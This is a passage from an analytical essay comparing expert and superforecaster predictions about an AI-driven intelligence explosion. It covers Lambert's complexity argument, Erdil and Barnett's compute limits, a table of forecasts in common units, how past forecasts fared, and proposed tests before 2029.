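Naam expects very fast progress but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon. If staff and compute keep growing as before, a feedback loop as weak as Naam estimates gives a pace of about 1.1 to 1.25.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argues from complexity against an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI will become central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, with more of the work becoming repetition as companies add agents and compute. His argument is a version of Paul Allen's complexity brake, applied to building language models.

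The main friction is that AI systems do best when they have a single score to improve. They can lower a model's error on a test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. The best human researchers make many improvements work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill. In post-training, for example, over 90 per cent of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

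Lambert therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. The same history can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. When effective compute grows exponentially, by the same factor every year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly the same number of points each year. If Lambert's straight line is on such an index, the pace is 1. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 already counts against a straight line, though Lambert did expect at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies.

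Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett base their objection on the limits on compute and data. According to Forethought, they doubted in 2025 that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, that is about two years of software progress, or one year of overall progress by Davidson and Houlden's conversion. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in November 2026 that with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, AI systems would have to keep improving how efficiently they use both, by many factors of ten. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they can.

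Erdil still gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such an explosion within three years, and describes it as something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden give the same range for ten years of progress in four months to a year, but their figures assume that full automation has already happened. Erdil's estimate does not assume this, so Erdil is arguably less sceptical than they are about a very steep explosion, though Erdil's description was offhand. The larger disagreement is about dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

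The table converts the forecasts into common units where they allow it.

| Forecast | Years of progress per calendar year | When it begins | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | at least 3 (60%), at least 10 (20%) | at full automation | until gains reach 6 to 16 factors of ten |
| Chan and colleagues | from 1 to 10 in 1.5 years | at full automation | while *r* stays above 1 |
| Patel | about 6 | between early 2027 and late 2028 | about a year, then superhuman AI |
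| Erdil and Barnett | no figure | 2040 (Erdil's median for full automation) | about one year's worth of progress |
| Naam | 1.1 to 1.25 | already under way | no end date |
| Lambert | about 1 | already under way | no end date |

### Group forecasts

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought that post-training improvements were the part of AI progress most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in the growth of physical compute was unlikely.

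The groups' estimates were closer when they assumed that AI systems were outperforming people on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts making forecasts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several factors of ten.

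The question is also stricter than it sounds, because the two years of threefold progress must start by January 2027 to end before 2029. If progress is twofold throughout 2027, it must average fourfold in 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Late in 2025 it asked them about steps towards self-improvement, including how well AI would solve hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on one benchmark to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030.

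### How have the forecasts done so far?

GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after that survey closed, so the experts' forecast for 2030 was about five years too slow. The size of the error is less certain, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the best four models had solved three between them. An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

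People who expect an explosion have also been wrong, sometimes in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. They had predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting an annual rate of $18 billion when it reached about $20 billion.

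Their dates have moved back and forth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their April 2025 model had, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. The next April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a less than 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

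Lifland and colleagues could not work out why the model had failed, so the new dates may be just as unstable. The sceptics have done no better on the same question. In September, Naam saw no signs of acceleration. Anthropic had probably been moving faster for almost a year by then, though outsiders still had little evidence of it.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But benchmark results don't settle the dispute about an explosion, because others can expect the same scores and still think human-level AI is far away if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Epoch AI describes this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between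 Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil and Barnett helped to found.

Nobody has yet been able to test the central forecasts of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities and the calculation by Chan and colleagues apply only after full automation. The AI Futures Project's forecast has a definite date but assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. If one happened, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be little evidence for either side.

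### What should each side see before 2029?

Some impressive results would not help show which side is right. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so both would be surprised if AI could not do these things.

A better test between Kokotajlo and Erdil is whether any leading company can continue its AI research without human researchers by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks one probably will, and Erdil's median date is twelve years later. If a company reaches that point, the next test is how much more efficient software becomes on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's central estimates imply far more than a tenfold gain. Erdil and Barnett would expect progress to slow after about the first tenfold gain.

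Naam's view would gain support if Anthropic's acceleration faded. If outside evaluators repeated METR's study in 2028 and allowed for growth in staff and compute, Naam's estimate implies they would find AI speeding up progress by a factor of at most about 1.25, unless the feedback had strengthened. Cotra's extrapolation implies a factor well above today's 1.7. Even if progress only kept its present pace, that would suggest AI's contribution was growing. Cotra points out that the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate while ideas are getting harder to find, so AI must contribute more and more just to keep progress from slowing again.

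If Lambert is right, progress on single scores will increasingly outpace progress on complete models. AI systems would keep setting records for low test error or fast training, but people would still have to decide which improvements to combine in a company's next main model, and doubling the number of AI agents would add little. Patel expects AI to take over those decisions too, and expects the gains to spread to work that has no automatic score. As an example, Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace a video editor. If AI could replace a video editor within a year or so of taking over AI research, that would support Patel's forecast over Lambert's.

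### Where do they agree?

Many sceptics also expect AI to surpass people in most fields. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and is undecided about an explosion, thinks AI will probably soon be far better than people at most or all kinds of thinking, and that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not one happens. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, argues that their best arguments show at most that others are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

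According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo also agree that their probabilities do not differ hugely, and that either is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

Superforecasters and experts agree much less about what a faster pace would do to the world. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the experts' was above 18 per cent. The gap did not close when they imagined a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would bring artificial general intelligence and change society enormously, whereas many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Chan and colleagues allow that the effects could be limited, because even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments,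 supply chains and regulators.
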